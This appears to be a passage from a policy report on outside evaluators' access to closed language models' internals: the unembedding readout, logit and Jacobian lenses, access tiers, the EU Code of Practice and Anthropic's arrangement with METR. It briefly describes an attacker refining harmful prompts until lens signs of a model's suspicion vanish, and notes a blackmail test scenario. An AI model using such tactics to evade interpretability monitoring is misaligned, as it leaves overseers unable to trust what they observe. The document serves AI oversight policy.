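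Supplying the readout takes little extra work for a provider that already returns hidden states. The model applies its readout every time it produces a token, so the parameters are already loaded and tested. The provider would have to export and document them for each version. Hosting a lens would take more effort because it requires additional computing power and rules about which results can leave the company's machines.

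A company might also object that lens readings are approximate and that people will misinterpret them. If a lens showed the word "fake" at a middle layer, a headline could easily present it as what the model secretly believed. The risk is real because lenses often produce noise in early layers or skip intermediate steps. But if the provider withheld the readout, researchers would still face the same approximations, and they would have a less accurate readout. The provider could instead publish test results for each layer so that users would know which readings to distrust.

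The objection does limit what anyone should conclude from a lens. One researcher told Bucknall and Trager in 2023 that no interpretability method was advanced enough to support confident claims about safety. Methods have improved since, but Anthropic's own team still doesn't consider the Jacobian lens sufficient for monitoring. An assessor could use a lens to find a possible problem, then test whether the problem is real by changing the prompt or editing the hidden state.

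### Studying an open model instead

Outsiders would need a closed model's readout much less if open models were good substitutes for closed ones. But Chlenski and colleagues found that open and closed models agreed more on answers than on which sentences mattered, partly because both often gave the correct answer.

Their breakdown by correct answer shows the size of this effect. Across all pairs of the eleven models, the median squared correlation was 0.72 for answers and 0.45 for the effects of deleting sentences. Among questions whose correct answer was yes, the medians were 0.50 and 0.43. Among the yes questions that both models answered correctly, the medians were 0.21 and 0.56, so the answers were less strongly correlated than the effects of deleting sentences.

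Whether answers agree more than reasons therefore depends on how one groups the questions. Under every grouping, though, agreement on reasons stayed between about 0.43 and 0.56, well below the maximum that noise would allow, which repeated measurements put at 0.91 or more. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, agreement on the effects fell to 0.17.

Chlenski and colleagues used the open model Qwen 2.5 14B to predict which sentence of a passage most influenced GPT-4o. In the third of prompts where a single sentence gave the answer the strongest support, Qwen picked the right sentence 82 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for a simple method based on shared words and 29 percent for chance. In the other two-thirds, Qwen was right only 47 percent of the time. The pattern was similar for all six models that the team treated as closed. Qwen's confidence did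 not help identify the prompts on which its predictions were reliable.

The comparisons of internal computation could not include the closed models. Among the open models, deleting a sentence moved the final hidden state by similar distances, with a median squared correlation of 0.84 between models. The models were much less consistent (0.20) in how closely that movement aligned with the direction from "no" to "yes", which is the difference between two rows of the unembedding matrix. An activation-only interface would let a researcher measure the distance in a closed model but not the alignment, on which the open models differed most.

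The team also applied the logit lens to ten pairs of open models. The readings agreed poorly in the early layers, and agreement began to rise about halfway through. The lens often works badly in early layers, which may explain some of the disagreement there. Even so, a researcher couldn't assume that an early-layer reading from Llama would hold for a closed model.

These tests used classification questions, which are far simpler than most tasks people give language models. The closed models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, all well behind the frontier by late 2026. An open model can still help a researcher decide what to look for, but they would then have to check the finding on the closed model.

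### Where access proposals place the readout

Writers on outside access usually divide it into three levels. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs, gray-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access covers all of the model's internals. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) describes most outside assessments as black-box. The four detailed lists of access types below include hidden states, sometimes under the broader term "activations", but none has a separate entry for the readout or for a lens.

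| Proposal | Hidden states | Logits | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bucknall and Trager | Under "inspecting" | Under "sampling" | Under "inspecting", as a separate item |
| Charnock and colleagues | Gray-box to view, white-box to change | Gray-box | Not a separate item |
| Brundage and colleagues | Under "model internals" | Under "sampling interfaces" | A separate item, with privacy protections |
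| Hurel and colleagues | Under "model internals (read)" | Under "query and inference" | In the same category as activations |

An evaluator who negotiates for "activations" might receive vectors without the means to turn them into words, even if both sides thought the agreement covered enough for interpretability work. The readout consists of weights, so a company that shares activations but no weights would leave it out by default.

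Some of these packages effectively include the readout. The white-box level that Charnock and colleagues propose gives evaluators full activations and logits and lets them change activations, which is more than they need to work around a missing readout. A company that accepted these terms would gain almost no secrecy by withholding the readout itself.

Hosting a lens is closer to what the literature proposes than releasing a file of its parameters. Shevlane proposed that developers let academic researchers run interpretability tests on a private model at arm's length. Bucknall and Trager's list includes letting users run their own calculations on internal values, and they note that someone could train a probe this way without seeing the values. Their interviewees disagreed about how much protection this would give. One thought researchers could map a model's internal structure without seeing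 the numbers, while another expected any such system to reveal a great deal about the architecture, including the number and size of its components.

Bucknall and Trager's recommendations were more modest than their list. For a research interface, they proposed information about the model, logits and a choice of sampling methods, stable versions, fine-tuning, and families of related models. They left hidden states out of these core features, although they expected access to internals to become more important if interpretability matured. Later proposals go further. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended deep access to non-public information, including model internals, in proportion to the purpose of each audit. Charnock and colleagues considered gray-box access clearly feasible for companies, but the package they proposed for that level includes log-probabilities and fine-tuning,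 not activations.

### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that develop general-purpose AI models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies one way to meet them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may also show compliance by other means, and the European Commission can take enforcement action, such as requesting access to a model, from August 2, 2026.

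The Code's standard for access is general. Hurel and colleagues quote a commitment to give independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", which they understand to include internal components of the model where appropriate. Charnock and colleagues describe the standard as "appropriate" access and say the Code doesn't explain what this means in practice. Under either wording, it is unclear whether a company that shares hidden states must also make them readable.

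There is a reasonable argument that providers should supply the readout to an evaluator who needs hidden states to look for concepts that nobody labeled in advance, because access to hidden states is not sufficient for that work without a readout or a lens. The argument is much weaker if the evaluator only plans to train a probe. Charnock and colleagues read the Code as requiring at least black-box access, and they place full access to activations among the "more innovative" practices that go beyond the state of the art. On that reading, a company could comply with the Code without providing any hidden states.

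The state of the art can change, however. Charnock and colleagues based their levels partly on what companies were known to have offered by January 2026, when they knew of no outside evaluator who had tested white-box access on a closed model. If companies begin to offer white-box access regularly, it will be harder to describe as experimental.

According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, a company can skip the Code's independent evaluation if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The requirement concerns evaluators, so it doesn't give academics or the public a general right to hidden states or lenses.

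### Outside assessors in late 2026

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced a much closer arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic described their access as broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without prior approval, but Anthropic can remove customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture.

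METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarizes a report by TechCrunch. METR may say publicly what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether METR considers the removal justified. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but, like METR, can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

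The reported terms don't specify what METR can do with the models' internals. "Internal tools" could include Anthropic's Jacobian lens for Claude, but the reports mention neither lenses nor hidden states. They also don't specify whether METR can run its own code on hidden states or only use tools that Anthropic's staff have built. An assessor who can use only the company's lens can't check that lens against another, which makes its findings less independent.

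The permission to remove architectural details could also affect what METR publishes. Layer numbers, the model's width and its vocabulary size would all seem to count as such details. METR could still report most lens results by giving each layer's depth as a percentage, as Anthropic's researchers did in their paper.

OpenAI has promised a similar approach, according to UA.News, and both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, have signed an agreement with the White House on independent evaluations. These commitments concern who may assess a company and how, but they don't establish that an assessor will receive a readout or a lens.

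### Public users, vetted researchers and embedded assessors

Most public users of closed models don't receive hidden states, so the readout alone would not let them use a lens. A hosted page that showed lens readings for new prompts, like the one suggested earlier for Claude, would be more useful to them.

Such a page would still carry risks. An attacker could rewrite a harmful prompt until signs of suspicion, such as the word "fake" in Anthropic's blackmail scenario, disappeared from the readings, then use it in the hope that the suspicion itself was gone. Hurel and colleagues' risk table includes a similar threat, that of a malicious actor using interpretability data to manipulate a model. If the provider normally hides the reasoning a model produces before it answers, lens readings from that reasoning might also reveal much of it, just as the logit lens recovered reasoning written in ROT-13.

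The provider could limit the page to the user's own prompt and the visible answer. It could also require accounts, watch for repeated attempts to refine harmful prompts, and remove the page if people misused it. Shevlane considers controls like these possible with a hosted service but not with released information. They would not stop every attacker, so a provider has good reason to begin with a few layers and a few words per layer.

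Vetted researchers have a stronger claim to the readout. Bucknall and Trager propose giving more sensitive access to people the company has established trust with, possibly under confidentiality agreements, and only as much as a project requires. They suggest that a board independent of the company's research could decide which projects qualify. A researcher comparing "yes" with "no" would need only two rows of the matrix, while one searching for unexpected words would need all of it or a hosted lens that accepts the researcher's own calculations.

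If the company has already approved such a researcher to receive hidden states from every layer, withholding the readout protects little. Supplying it would save the researcher the work of reconstructing it and would remove a source of error. The agreement should still let the researcher publish lens results, since Bucknall and Trager warn that confidentiality terms can prevent people from publishing work that depends on sensitive information.

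Embedded assessors can apply the readout on the provider's machines without taking away a copy of the parameters, which removes most of the concerns about releasing it to outsiders. An assessor could still leak information, but the provider already accepts that risk when it grants access comparable to an employee's. To work independently, the assessor would need permission to choose prompts and layers, decode probe directions and differences between hidden states, and fit a lens that the provider did not design.
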